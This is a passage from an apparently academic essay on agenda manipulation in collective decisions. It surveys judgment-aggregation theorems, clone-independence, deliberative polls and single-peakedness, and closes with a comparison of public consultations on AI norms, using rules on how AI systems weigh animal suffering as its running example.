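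### What is left of Riker's argument

Riker's defenders can give up many of his historical cases and keep the idea of heresthetic. *In Riker's Footsteps* (2009), a review of Mackie's book and two others by the political scientist Iain McLean, cites heresthetic histories of countries other than the United States, including McLean's own work on Britain. That work covers the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, tariffs that raised landowners' income from grain. On McLean's account, Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington got repeal through a Parliament full of landowners partly by making it a question of famine in Ireland and of keeping the Queen's government going.

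Such cases are some evidence that politicians sometimes win by changing the subject. But as with Riker's cases, historians have to infer what each group wanted from speeches and votes, which a strategic politician would use to misrepresent his preferences. The flying club and the laboratory experiments are better evidence that an agenda can change a result, though the historical cases better show that people try to do this when the stakes are high.

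Riker's conclusion about democracy is harder to defend. The political theorist Albert Weale challenged it in *Social Choice versus Populism?* (1984). If cycles and manipulation make votes on policy meaningless, they should also make votes that remove officials meaningless, and Riker's liberal view depends on those votes.

Dowding defends Riker on this point. Riker used "arbitrary" to mean that a result need not reflect voters' sincere preferences, not that it was random. The liberal view requires only that officials who behave well be more likely to keep their jobs than officials who behave badly. But this is a weaker claim than Riker's statement that outcomes are meaningless. If results are linked to performance at all, they carry some information about what voters think.

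Ingham objects that Riker's theory sets too low a standard for elections. He imagines a rule under which an incumbent loses only if a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice all come up six. Voters could still remove officials in principle, which is all that Riker's definition requires. Ingham then strengthens the definition to require that any majority can be sure of removing an incumbent. Even then, voters would have no influence over policy if every candidate came from the same social class and held the same unpopular views.

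He argues that Riker's scepticism, if justified, is a better argument for assemblies in which citizens decide policy themselves. Riker disliked such proposals, including one for a national system of citizens' juries to instruct members of Congress. But a majority of an assembly can block any proposal by voting against it, whether or not there is a popular will or a Condorcet winner.

The power to block proposals is valuable, but it does not solve the problem of agenda control. In the triangle example, a majority could have blocked each of the three proposals that together left everyone worse off, but a majority voted for each one. Ingham's assembly gives citizens control over policy only to the extent that they can decide what comes to a vote.

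## Theorems on adding or removing questions and options

An organiser can reverse a group's conclusion by replacing one question with two others, without changing the order of votes, the voting rule or anyone's opinion. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank whose three-member board settles each question by majority vote. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but he knows that most members think they won't. He drops the question about prices and instead asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would make prices rise. One member answers yes to both. Another expects no growth but thinks growth would raise prices, and the third expects growth but doesn't think it would raise prices. Both propositions pass by two to one, and together they imply that prices will rise.

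The same can happen in the organiser's assembly. Marta, Owen and Leila have settled views on three questions about animals.

| | Does animal suffering matter morally? | If it matters morally, should AI systems weigh it? | Should AI systems weigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owen | No | Yes | No |
| Leila | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the organiser asks only the third question, the assembly decides that AI systems should not weigh animal suffering. If she asks only the first two, it accepts two statements that together imply they should. The members answer honestly both times. Asking all three doesn't solve the problem, because the majority's answers contradict one another even though each member's answers are consistent.

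The "if" in the second question has its meaning from formal logic, so the statement is false only when animal suffering matters and AI systems should still not weigh it. Owen therefore accepts it just because he thinks animal suffering doesn't matter. In ordinary English he might reject it, and an organiser who uses such questions would have to explain the difference.

Lawyers noticed the problem before economists did. In *Strategic Behavior in Judgment Aggregation*, Baumeister, Rothe and Selker (2017) trace its study to Kornhauser and Sager, who observed in 1986 that each condition for guilt can have the support of a majority of judges even when a majority thinks the defendant innocent.

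### Independence and implicit consensus

In Dietrich's theory, the agenda X is only the set of propositions the group must judge and their negations. Each proposition and its negation form an issue. A member's judgment set J contains the propositions she accepts, and it is rational if it answers every question without contradiction. An aggregation rule F turns the judgment sets J₁, …, Jₙ of three or more members into one for the group, F(J₁, …, Jₙ). Dietrich requires F to accept any combination of rational judgment sets and always return a rational one. Majority voting fails this requirement on Marta's three questions.

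He then considers two further conditions. The first, independence, requires that the group's answer to each question depend only on the members' answers to that question. In symbols, for any proposition p in X and any two sets of opinions J₁, …, Jₙ and J′₁, …, J′ₙ, if p ∈ Jᵢ exactly when p ∈ J′ᵢ for every member i, then p ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) exactly when p ∈ F(J′₁, …, J′ₙ). This is the counterpart for judgments of the independence condition in Arrow's theorem.

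Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, question independence by asking why a group's view on one question should ignore its members' views on others that seem relevant. For example, Marta's reasons for thinking that AI systems should weigh animal suffering bear on whether they should. But Dietrich and List also prove that a rule without independence sometimes lets a member pull the group's answer to one question towards her own by misreporting her answers to others.

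The second condition, implicit consensus preservation, requires the group to respect everything on which all its members agree, including what follows from their answers. Dietrich defines the scope of X as the set of all propositions that the answers to X always settle. It contains everything one can build from the agenda's propositions with "and", "or" and "not". Formally, the condition is that, for every proposition r in the scope, if each Jᵢ entails r, then F(J₁, …, Jₙ) entails r.

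This is the same as requiring that F(J₁, …, Jₙ) always be one of J₁, …, Jₙ. For example, Marta, Owen and Leila are each committed to the statement "all of Marta's answers are right, or all of Owen's are, or all of Leila's are", so the group must be too. A complete set of answers can satisfy that statement only by matching one of theirs. The group need not follow the same person every time.

The condition is hard to satisfy even when the questions are unrelated. Suppose the assembly votes on a rule about animals, a rule about future people and a rule about reporting, and each of three members wants a different one of these and no other. Each rule fails by two to one, so the group adopts none, even though all three members think there should be at least one.

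### When only a dictator satisfies both

According to Dietrich's Theorem 1, all aggregation rules meeting both conditions are dictatorial if and only if the agenda has more than two issues and is not nested. A rule is dictatorial if the group's judgment set always matches the same member's.

A nested agenda is a chain of propositions in which each entails the next. Dietrich's example is a bank board judging whether prices will grow by at most 1 per cent, at most 2 per cent, and so on. The assembly would face a nested agenda if the organiser asked whether the rule on animals should be at least as strict as level 3, at least level 2 and at least level 1. A consistent member who says yes to one level also says yes to every lower level, so one number sums up her answers. Majority voting then gives the group the answers of the member with the median number, much as in Black's theorem.

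Agendas with two issues avoid the problem for a different reason. With an odd number of members, any two majorities share at least one member, so the majority's answers on the two issues always match some member's judgment set. Three majorities may have no member in common, as in the table above.

Dietrich's proof first shows that, if the agenda is not nested, a coalition that is decisive on one question, meaning it gets its way when everyone else disagrees, must be decisive on every question. The rest of the argument can use Marta, Owen and Leila to stand for three groups that make up the whole assembly, each with members who give identical answers. Each group disagrees with the other two on exactly one question: Owen's on whether suffering matters, Leila's on the conditional, and Marta's on whether AI systems should weigh it. The assembly must adopt one group's complete answers, so that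 group prevails against everyone else on the question where it stands alone and is therefore decisive on every question.

That group can then be divided in two, with everyone else in a third group, and the same three sets of answers assigned again. One of these three groups must be decisive. It can't be the third, because the original group always wins against it, so it is one of the two halves. Repeating the division leaves one decisive person. Every agenda that has more than two issues and is not nested contains three propositions on which opinions can divide in this way, so the theorem covers nearly all agendas.

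Dropping the implicit consensus condition, which may seem too strong, does not in general remove the difficulty. Dietrich and List prove a theorem that does not use it and also covers questions with numerical answers. Their example is a panel of three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. The median estimates are €106,000 and 26 million workers, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Anyone who commissions the panel can get either GDP figure by choosing which quantities to ask about.

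Their theorem applies whenever three or more questions constrain one another, as Marta's do. No rule can then do all of the following:

- accept every combination of consistent answers
- return consistent answers
- treat members equally
- favour neither side when the group divides between two complete sets of answers
- satisfy independence
- leave the result alone when one more member comes round to it

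### Three kinds of agenda-insensitivity

Dietrich uses these conditions to work out when the choice of agenda would not matter. A rule is agenda-insensitive if its collective judgments do not change when the organiser adds or removes other questions. Strictly, the property belongs to a family of rules, one for each agenda the organiser could feasibly set, and it has three versions.

Basic insensitivity means that any two feasible agendas X and X′ give the same group answer on any question that appears on both. In symbols, for every p in both agendas, p ∈ F_X(J₁∩X, …, Jₙ∩X) exactly when p ∈ F_X′(J₁∩X′, …, Jₙ∩X′). Dietrich proves that this is equivalent to independence plus coherence. Coherence means that when the organiser adds questions, the members can answer the new ones in at least one way that leaves the group's old answers unchanged.

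Independence follows because Dietrich assumes that the organiser could always ask any question by itself. If she asks just whether AI systems should weigh animal suffering, the group's answer can depend only on the members' answers to that question. If the group's answer must be the same on every longer agenda, it can depend only on those same answers on the longer agendas too.

Full insensitivity extends the protection to conclusions that follow from the group's answers. Majority voting can violate it with only two questions. In the three-person assembly, one member wanted rules on both animals and future people, another wanted only the rule on animals, and the third wanted only the rule on future people. Separate votes passed both rules. If the organiser asks only "Should there be both rules?", the answer is no by two to one. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) calls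 combining issues to change the result a "bundling attack".

Focal insensitivity protects only propositions that every member accepts, explicitly or by implication. Dietrich thinks reversing one of these is particularly bad because it overrules everybody.

| Version | Conditions it requires | Where only a dictator is left |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Independence and coherence | On "strongly connected" agendas, if the group adopts any complete set of answers that all members share |
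| Full | Independence for every proposition in the scope, and coherence even when new questions replace the old ones and settle at least as much | On every agenda with more than one issue, unless the group's answers never vary |
| Focal | Implicit consensus preservation, if the group adopts any complete set of answers that all members share | Nowhere by itself; combined with basic insensitivity, on every agenda with more than two issues that is not nested |

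Strongly connected agendas are a much smaller class than those Theorem 1 covers. Roughly, a chain of implications must link every proposition on such an agenda to every other, and each implication may rely on further propositions as assumptions. Ranking three or more options is one example, for which the result reduces to Arrow's theorem. Marta's three questions are not strongly connected.

These results nearly prove that no design for an assembly is outcome-neutral, but they fall short in several ways. They show that, unless someone is a dictator, at least one combination of opinions makes two feasible agendas lead to conflicting results. A particular assembly may not hold those opinions. For example, if Leila accepted the conditional, she would agree with Marta on everything, and all the agendas made from the three questions would lead to the same conclusion.

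The results also depend on which agendas are feasible. If an assembly's rules forbade the organiser to ask for a conclusion without also asking for the reasons, Dietrich's derivation of independence would fail. The results further assume that members' judgments stay the same whatever the organiser asks. Dietrich notes that if asking a question changes what people think, the organiser has another means of control, which his model leaves out.

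Most importantly for the organiser, each version compares only matters that are on both agendas. If one agenda includes animals and the other omits them, the second produces no judgment about animals, so the two results do not conflict and no condition fails. The theorems therefore apply to how she asks about animals and what else she asks, but they do not settle whether she should ask about animals at all. The effect of leaving animals out depends on the default that then stays in force.

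### Spoilers and clones

Similar questions arise when a group chooses one option from a list. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987), Nicolaus Tideman recalls that when he was twelve, his classmates nominated him and a girl named Michelle for class treasurer. After a quick calculation, he nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have beaten him by 23 to 13 without Charlotte in the race. In that case, Charlotte was a spoiler, meaning an option that cannot win but whose presence changes who does.

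An organiser could do the same to the strict rule on animals by listing two nearly identical versions of it. Tideman calls options clones if no voter ranks any other option between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if it meets two conditions whenever the list contains clones:

- An option in the set of clones wins if and only if some member of the set still wins after one of its members leaves the list.
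- An option outside the set wins if and only if it still wins after any one clone leaves.

Plurality voting, in which each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins, fails this test, as the class election shows. Approval voting, which lets people vote for as many options as they like, can also fail if people approve only their favourite. The Borda count fails in the opposite direction, because adding a copy that everyone ranks just below an option raises that option's score relative to the others. This is close to how beer won at the reception after the organiser added wine, gin, whisky and vodka.

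The alternative vote passes the independence-of-clones test. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to the next choice, so Charlotte's 11 votes would go to Michelle. The alternative vote is the one-winner form of the single transferable vote, which Freeman, Brill and Conitzer later proved is the only runoff method based on awarding points for positions that has an independence-of-clones property. However, the alternative vote can still eliminate a Condorcet winner, and an option can lose because a voter ranked it higher.

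Tideman's own proposal, ranked pairs, avoids both faults. It compares all the options one-to-one, accepts the result with the largest majority, then the next largest, and so on, skipping any result that contradicts those already accepted. In the class election it would place Michelle and Charlotte above Tideman. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, report that the original version failed in a small set of cases and that a particular way of breaking ties prevents these failures.

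So an organiser can protect an assembly from duplicate options fairly easily by choosing a suitable voting rule, but the protection is limited because the definition of a clone is narrow. In the original cycle, the strict and mild rules look like two versions of the same idea, but they are not clones because Tom ranks the option of having no rule between them.

### Losing options that change the result

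There is an impossibility theorem for options that are not clones. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, asked whether a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins by entering or leaving an election. Their candidates are people with preferences of their own, but the same question arises in an assembly when a sponsor or the organiser might withdraw a draft.

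Let C be the full list of at least three candidates and P the preferences of everyone involved. For any list A drawn from C, a voting procedure V picks one winner, V(A, P), from A. The choice may depend only on how the voters rank the candidates in A.

- Unanimity: if all voters rank the same candidate in A first, that candidate wins.
- Candidate stability: for every P and every losing candidate a, V(C, P) = V(C without a, P). Withdrawing one loser from the full list changes nothing.

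In the 1998 draft, Dutta and colleagues prove that a procedure meeting both conditions is dictatorial, meaning that one voter's favourite wins whenever all the candidates, or all but one, are on the list. The published version assumes that candidates like themselves best. Ehlers and Weymark (2001), in *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice*, restate the published theorems and prove two of them more simply. If no candidate is a voter, the same conclusion follows from the milder requirement that no candidate would prefer the result of her own withdrawal. If candidates can vote, the theorem needs the stronger condition above and a form of unanimity that disregards each candidate's vote for herself.

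The conditions are weak because they compare the full list only with lists one candidate shorter. Arrow's theorem doesn't directly imply the result, because a procedure can meet both conditions even if its choices don't fit any single group ranking.

Dutta and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same three rankings that Ines, Tom and Ruth have. The group votes on the strict rule against the mild one, and then on the winner against having no rule. If everyone looks ahead, the mild rule wins. If the losing option of having no rule is removed, the strict rule beats the mild one by two to one. Ruth likes having no rule best, but she prefers the strict rule to the mild one, so she would gain by withdrawing her favourite.

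Like Dietrich's theorem, this one shows only that some set of rankings causes trouble. A Condorcet winner is still one after a losing option leaves, so any procedure that always elects the Condorcet winner is safe whenever one exists. Plurality voting is not safe even then. With a Condorcet procedure, trouble can arise only when majorities cycle or tie, which seems to be rare in large elections but may be less so in small groups or when options vary in several dimensions. *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures* (2004) reports that allowing several winners doesn't remove the problem. A serial dictatorship remains, in which one voter decides and others matter only where she leaves a choice open.

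Candidate stability protects a group only against the removal of losers. If the organiser leaves out the option that would have won, the result changes under every procedure, even dictatorship, because an option that isn't on the list can't win.

### Ways out, and what each costs

One way to avoid Theorem 1 is to use only nested agendas. The organiser could ask only how strict a rule on animals should be, on a single scale. Majority voting then satisfies independence and implicit consensus. But she can't also ask why, or put future people on the same agenda. Separate votes on each subject don't fully solve this. Suppose three members want strictness levels of 1, 2 and 3 on animals, and 2, 3 and 1 respectively on future people. The median is 2 on both, a combination that no member chose.

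Members' opinions may also be less varied than the theorems allow. Baumeister and colleagues cite a condition due to Christian List, which requires that the members can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle then belongs to every majority, so the majority's answers match hers and are consistent. Marta, Owen and Leila can't form such a line, because each is alone on one question and would have to stand at one of the two ends. The organiser can't count on this condition in advance, because it depends on who comes and what they think. She could guarantee it by recruiting people whose views line up, but that would be a worse form of control than the one she was trying to avoid. Discussion might bring opinions into line without such selection, but that is a separate question.

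She could also require the group to respect only what members agree on explicitly. When the questions are logically unrelated, majority voting then meets every remaining condition, though the group may adopt no rule when everyone wants at least one. When the questions are connected, the results can be strange. One rule for Marta's agenda satisfies independence without a dictator. Under it, the group accepts that animal suffering matters only if all members do, and accepts each of the other two statements unless all members reject it. Its answers are always consistent, and dropping a question never changes the answers to the others. But with Marta, Owen and Leila, the group concludes that animal suffering does not matter and that AI systems should weigh it, which no member believes. The rule's thresholds also favour certain answers from the start, so whoever sets them has much of the influence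 that the organiser lost.

The last option is to give up independence and accept some sensitivity to the agenda. Baumeister and colleagues describe several such methods, which lead to different conclusions for the three members.

- Under a premise-based procedure, members vote on the reasons and derive the conclusion. The result is that AI systems should weigh animal suffering, against the wishes of two members out of three.
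- Under a conclusion-based procedure, members vote only on the conclusion. The answer is no, and the group has no collective reasons to give for it.
- Under a sequential procedure, members vote on the questions in a fixed order and skip any that earlier answers have settled. The majority loses on whichever question comes last, so each of the three members' complete answers can become the group's.
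- The Kemeny rule picks the consistent set of answers with the fewest disagreements with the members' answers, added up over all members. Marta's, Owen's and Leila's sets tie with four disagreements each.

The organiser can easily break the tie under the Kemeny rule by adding a question, such as "Does animal suffering matter morally, and should AI systems weigh it?" Each person's answers to the other questions already determine their answer to this one. Only Marta says yes, so her set now has six disagreements, while Owen's and Leila's have five. Owen and Leila both reject weighing animal suffering, so the group now rejects it too. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) studies this kind of influence, in which an outsider adds or deletes issues so that the group reaches the conclusions she wants.

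Except for the conclusion-based procedure, these methods also give members opportunities to vote strategically. Dietrich and List note that whether members do so depends on how much they know about others' judgments and whether they care about answering truthfully.

An organiser who wants to avoid picking a method could publish the majority's answer to each of the three questions and admit that the answers conflict. That would accurately report what the members think, but a developer can't follow all three answers and so would decide which majority to overrule.

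## Whether discussion makes the agenda matter less

Most of the theorems and experiments described so far treat members' opinions as settled before the first vote. But members of an assembly spend much of their time talking, and some change their minds. In *Deliberative Democracy and Social Choice*, the political theorist David Miller (1992), not the Nicholas Miller cited earlier, argued that discussion makes a group less vulnerable to arbitrary results and strategic voting because it tends to make preferences single-peaked. If he is right, a good discussion removes much of an agenda setter's power before anyone votes.

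### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, argue that discussion can create the conditions for meaningful majority decisions without producing unanimity, which is rare in groups of any size. It is enough for members to come to agree on what they disagree about, which Christian List calls meta-agreement.

The argument is that discussion leads members to settle on one respect in which the options differ and to place the options in the same order along it, so that their preferences become single-peaked on that line. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) give the example of a group discussing power stations, whose members learn that coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most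 expensive. Someone who cares most about the environment will rank wind first, then gas, then coal, while someone who cares most about cost will have the reverse ranking. They still disagree about what to build, but nobody ranks gas last, so majorities cannot cycle.

Dryzek and List expect discussion to make the agenda matter less because people who want to convince others have to give reasons the others could accept, and those reasons show which differences between the options are important.

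### Measuring how close a group is to one line

Few groups of any size fit one line perfectly. List and colleagues measure how close a group comes as S = m/n, where n is the number of members and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit the same line.

With three options, a ranking fits a line unless it puts the middle option last. S is therefore the share of members whose rankings fit when the middle option is the one that the fewest members rank last. Ines ranks "no rule" last, Tom the strict rule and Ruth the mild rule, so one of their rankings fails to fit whichever option is in the middle, and S is 2/3. In an assembly of 20 where nine members rank "no rule" last, eight the strict rule and three the mild rule, the mild rule goes in the middle and S is 17/20, or 0.85.

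With three options and no ties, 2/3 is the lowest possible score. With k options the minimum is 2^(k−1)/k!, which is 1/3 for four options and 2/15 for five. This is because each ranking fits 2^(k−1) of the k! orderings of the options, so an ordering fits that share of the members on average, and the best ordering fits at least that share.

If S is 1, there is no cycle. If S is below 1, a cycle is possible, but List and colleagues confirmed with a million random sets of rankings that it becomes less likely as S rises. Suppose 50 members of an assembly of 101 have Ines's ranking, 50 have Tom's and one has Ruth's. S is about 0.99, but the strict rule beats the mild rule by 51 to 50, the mild rule beats no rule by 100 to 1, and no rule beats the strict rule by 51 to 50. An organiser who controlled the order of votes could get any of the three. A cycle with S this high requires two almost equal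 camps, so it should be rare.

### What the deliberative polls found

List and colleagues tested the argument with deliberative polls, a method that Fishkin, one of the paper's authors, developed. Organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants spend a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning panels of experts and policy makers, then answer the original questions again. The data cover 13 issues in nine polls, with 132 to 343 participants ranking three to five options on each issue.

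S rose by 0.101 on average, so about ten more people in every hundred fitted the best line after the weekend. The size of the rise depended on how much public attention the issue had already received.

| Issues | Number | Earlier public attention | Average change in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas electricity policies; sharing tax revenue between towns around New Haven | 7 | Low | +0.141 |
| Goals for Texas electricity supply | 3 | Moderate | +0.116 |
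| New Haven airport; Australia's head of state; the British monarchy | 3 | High | −0.006 |

The issues that had received the most attention also had only three options, and so a higher minimum score. List and colleagues adjusted for this and found the same pattern. They had expected it, because people who have heard an issue debated for years have less to gain from a weekend of discussion. The treatment of animals by AI systems has probably had less public attention than the British monarchy, so the results of an assembly on it may be closer to the first row.

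The largest rise was on revenue sharing, where the number of participants who fitted the best line went from 68 to 106 out of 132.

Discussion seems to have caused at least some of these changes. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. The rise on revenue sharing came largely or entirely in the part of the weekend when each half discussed it, so the briefing materials sent beforehand did not cause it. The rise was also larger among participants who could answer more factual questions at the end (0.147, against 0.052 for the others), but this is weaker evidence because nobody assigned people to learn more or less.

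Agreement on the best option fell on nine of the 13 issues, and tended to fall most where S rose most, so participants were not simply coming to share the same view.

Riker was pessimistic about voting, but he accepted that a common view of the political dimension would prevent cycles. He expected discussion to produce such a view only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without having received much attention.

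These results are weaker evidence about agenda control than they might seem, because all 13 issues had a Condorcet winner before the discussion as well as after it. The polls therefore contain no case in which discussion removed a cycle. Even if nobody had met, the order of a series of sincere one-to-one votes would not have affected the result. The weekend did change the winner on eight issues, so whoever designs such a discussion may have more influence than whoever decides the order of the votes afterwards.

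In the two polls that asked people to rank five goals for electricity supply, only 33 and 36 per cent of participants gave rankings after the weekend that fitted the best line.

### Why a shared topic may not produce a shared line

In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue that each of the three steps requires more than it appears to, and that meta-agreement may be harder to reach than agreement on the answer.

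To place the options on a single line, members have to agree on two opposed values, since people who judged the options by one value, such as safety, would all rank them the same way. An option with more of one value must also always have less of the other. Suppose the assembly sees its choice as animal welfare against the freedom of users. A rule under which an AI system mentions welfare problems but never refuses a request might do fairly well on both, and then the options would not fit on a single line.

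Members must also agree on the facts. Two people may both want less animal suffering, but one thinks a strict rule would achieve it and the other thinks farmers would switch to a system without the rule. They would order the options differently on the same scale. Ottonelli and Porello think many political disputes are of this kind.

On this account, a member is irrational if her ranking still does not fit the line after everyone has accepted the scale and the facts. But the others can't tell whether she accepted the scale in the same sense they did until they see her ranking. Ruth might agree that the assembly is deciding how strict to be and still rank the mild rule last because she worries about vagueness. This is a sensible reason, and a group that dismissed it to fit everyone on a single line would lose a useful objection.

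The Texas polls give some support to these doubts. Five of them asked about nearly the same four ways of meeting electricity demand, but the best-fitting line after discussion took three different forms.

- Fossil fuels, renewables, conservation, buying power from elsewhere (two polls)
- Renewables, conservation, fossil fuels, buying power from elsewhere (two polls)
- Fossil fuels, conservation, renewables, buying power from elsewhere (one poll)

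If all the participants had come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, the line would probably be the same in every poll. Local conditions may explain some of the variation, and in some polls another line may have fitted almost as many people.

Ottonelli and Porello's argument concerns why preferences might line up. It does not show that they fail to, and they accept that preferences can become single-peaked without any shared understanding. List and colleagues also mention that people may copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. Whether cycles occur depends only on the rankings, so the reason preferences line up makes no difference to preventing them. The reason does matter if the organiser wants to present the winning option as a compromise on a scale that the members recognise.

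### Who speaks first

The polls show only the rankings before and after the weekend. Rafiee Rad and Roy's *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) uses computer simulations to study what might happen in between. In their model, participants take turns announcing their rankings, and after each announcement the others may move some way towards it. This usually brought the group closer to a looser form of single-peakedness that allows ties. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them.

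Small changes of mind can create a cycle. If the odd member out in the assembly of 101 had started by ranking no rule first, the mild rule second and the strict rule last, everyone's rankings would have fitted a single line from no rule to the strict rule, and the mild rule would have won. Swapping her last two options would then be enough to create the cycle.

Another difficulty is that, in a simple version of the model, the organiser can still decide the result by choosing who speaks first. Each listener in this version moves halfway to the ranking just announced. If Ines speaks first, Tom moves the strict rule from last place to second, and Ruth moves it from second to first. The strict rule now beats the mild rule by two to one and beats having no rule unanimously, so the cycle is gone. In the same way, the mild rule wins if Tom speaks first, and having no rule wins if Ruth does.

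*Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, finds that the first speaker has a strong advantage in simulated groups of up to 99. In groups of 26 or more, the final group ranking was at least as close to the first speaker's original ranking as to anyone else's in over a third of the simulations. The figure was about 8 per cent for a participant who neither spoke first nor had the most influence over others. Speaking second helped less, and order made no difference from fifth place on. The advantage arises because the second speaker has already moved towards the first speaker's ranking before speaking. It also tended to be larger where the group's rankings moved closer to fitting a single line, so some of the apparent gain in structure may come from everyone following the same person.

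In simulations by Rafiee Rad and colleagues, the advantage of speaking first was much smaller when participants never gave another person's opinion more weight than their own. The researchers expect it would also shrink if a large group split into small ones, as deliberative polls do, but they have not tested this. The simulated participants start with random rankings and never exchange reasons, so the numbers are not estimates for a real assembly.

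In his master's thesis, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, Sahrani (2025) objects that participants in Rafiee Rad and Roy's model never discuss what the options are like. In his own model, they also revise their beliefs about where each option stands on several policy questions. Discussion of this kind reduced cycles and moved groups closer to a single line. When he compared the model with data from America in One Room, a deliberative experiment, a measure he calls ego predicted people's influence on others better than knowledge did. Even if the better-informed participants in the polls lined up more, others may not have listened to them.

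### Where the line comes from

Even if members come to share a line by exchanging good reasons, that line may have been in the materials from the start. The four options on revenue sharing in New Haven were full local control, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share, and a state requirement to share. In that order, they run from no compulsion to full compulsion. This was the best-fitting line both before and after discussion, and S rose by far the most on this issue. The participants may have learned to see the dispute as the organisers had already described it.

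List and colleagues think the clear ordering helped, and it probably did. But the same subject allowed other options, such as sharing revenue only for schools or only with the poorest towns, which differ in what the money is for, not just in how much compulsion they involve. The polls did not compare different sets of options or briefing materials on the same issue. List and colleagues also leave open how much of the effect came from the small groups and how much from the expert sessions.

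An organiser can therefore choose options that fall along a single line. Asking only how strict a rule on animals should be makes cycles unlikely, but it also turns a question about whose interests count into a question about degree. Members with other concerns, like Ruth, then have no option that expresses those concerns.

### Which powers remain after discussion

Discussion weakens control over the order of votes more than it weakens other kinds of agenda control, because it can increase the chance of a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. But the polls had a Condorcet winner even without discussion, so discussion helps most in groups whose opinions are unusually divided.

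Grouping the options is harder to defend against. Suppose 40 members like the strict rule best, 20 the mild rule and 40 no rule, and everyone else's second choice is the mild rule. All their rankings fit on one line from the strict rule to no rule, and the mild rule beats each of the others by 60 to 40. The organiser then asks members to choose between adopting the mild rule and going on to decide between the other two. If everyone votes for the set that contains their favourite, the mild rule loses by 80 to 20. Discussion may help members look ahead and vote for the mild rule, but free discussion did not have that effect in Cohen, Levine and Plott's experiment.

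List's *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (2017) treats deliberation as a way to avoid some of the impossibility results. Deliberation might persuade Leila to accept Marta's answer to the second of their three questions about animals, which would remove the conflict between the majority's answers. But the polls measured how people ranked options, not whether their answers to connected questions became consistent, so they don't show how often deliberation removes such conflicts.

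Discussion does not let people choose an option that the organiser has left off the list. In 1999 Australians voted on whether to replace the Queen with a president appointed by parliament. Among people who had not taken part in the deliberative poll, including a sample of 3,439 interviewed just after the referendum, the Condorcet winner was a directly elected president. That option was not on the ballot, and the proposal lost. In the deliberative poll, the number of participants who liked the parliamentary model best rose from 69 to 209 out of 343, and that model became the Condorcet winner. Informed voters may have been happier with the choice on offer, but most voters had not taken part in the weekend of discussion.

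Organisers can share the task of choosing options without handing it to participants. In a poll on democratic reform described in Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*, Fishkin and his colleagues had a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals. A balanced panel makes a partisan list less likely, but its members may all overlook the same proposal.

Even when members agree perfectly on how to arrange the options along a single line, the default still gives power to whoever sets the agenda, as the yes-or-no vote on one draft rule showed. Discussion would have helped the median member there only if she could have used what she learned to propose a rule of her own. Participants in deliberative polls cannot propose their own options, because they answer the same questions at the end as at the beginning. The fixed questions let researchers measure how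 opinions change, but if a group decides during the weekend that the organisers have asked the wrong question, it has no way to answer a better one.

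## Who sets the agenda when the public is consulted on AI norms

AI companies, universities and non-profit groups have begun to ask members of the public how AI systems should behave. Some run deliberative polls, in which participants cannot replace a question they think is the wrong one. Others run online surveys or let people vote on written statements. In all six consultations compared below, the organisers chose the topic. Only one of the six was about animals, and none was about future people.

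### Who chose the topics

The newest consultation is Meta's forum on AI wearables, such as glasses with an AI assistant. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), which guided the forum's design, reports that participants discussed policy proposals on data sharing, the role of government and companies, and rules for AI glasses.

In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part, with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash as industry partners. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives two guiding questions: "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" A month earlier, the lab had taken the proposals for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*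 from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions. The law does not cover generative systems such as chatbots, so a participant who cared most about chatbots had no proposal on them to judge.

The consultation on animals was the fifth round of Global Dialogues, a series run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Its partner was the Earth Species Project, a non-profit that develops AI to decode animal communication. Earth Species Project's *What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication* (2025) reports 1,057 participants from 67 countries.

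OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts that OpenAI had selected, and they did not read the Model Spec itself.

The oldest of the six is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. About 1,000 American adults voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the most widely supported ones.

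| Consultation | Who settled the topic | What participants responded to | What participants could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wearables (2026) | The organisers | Policy proposals | Nothing that others voted on |
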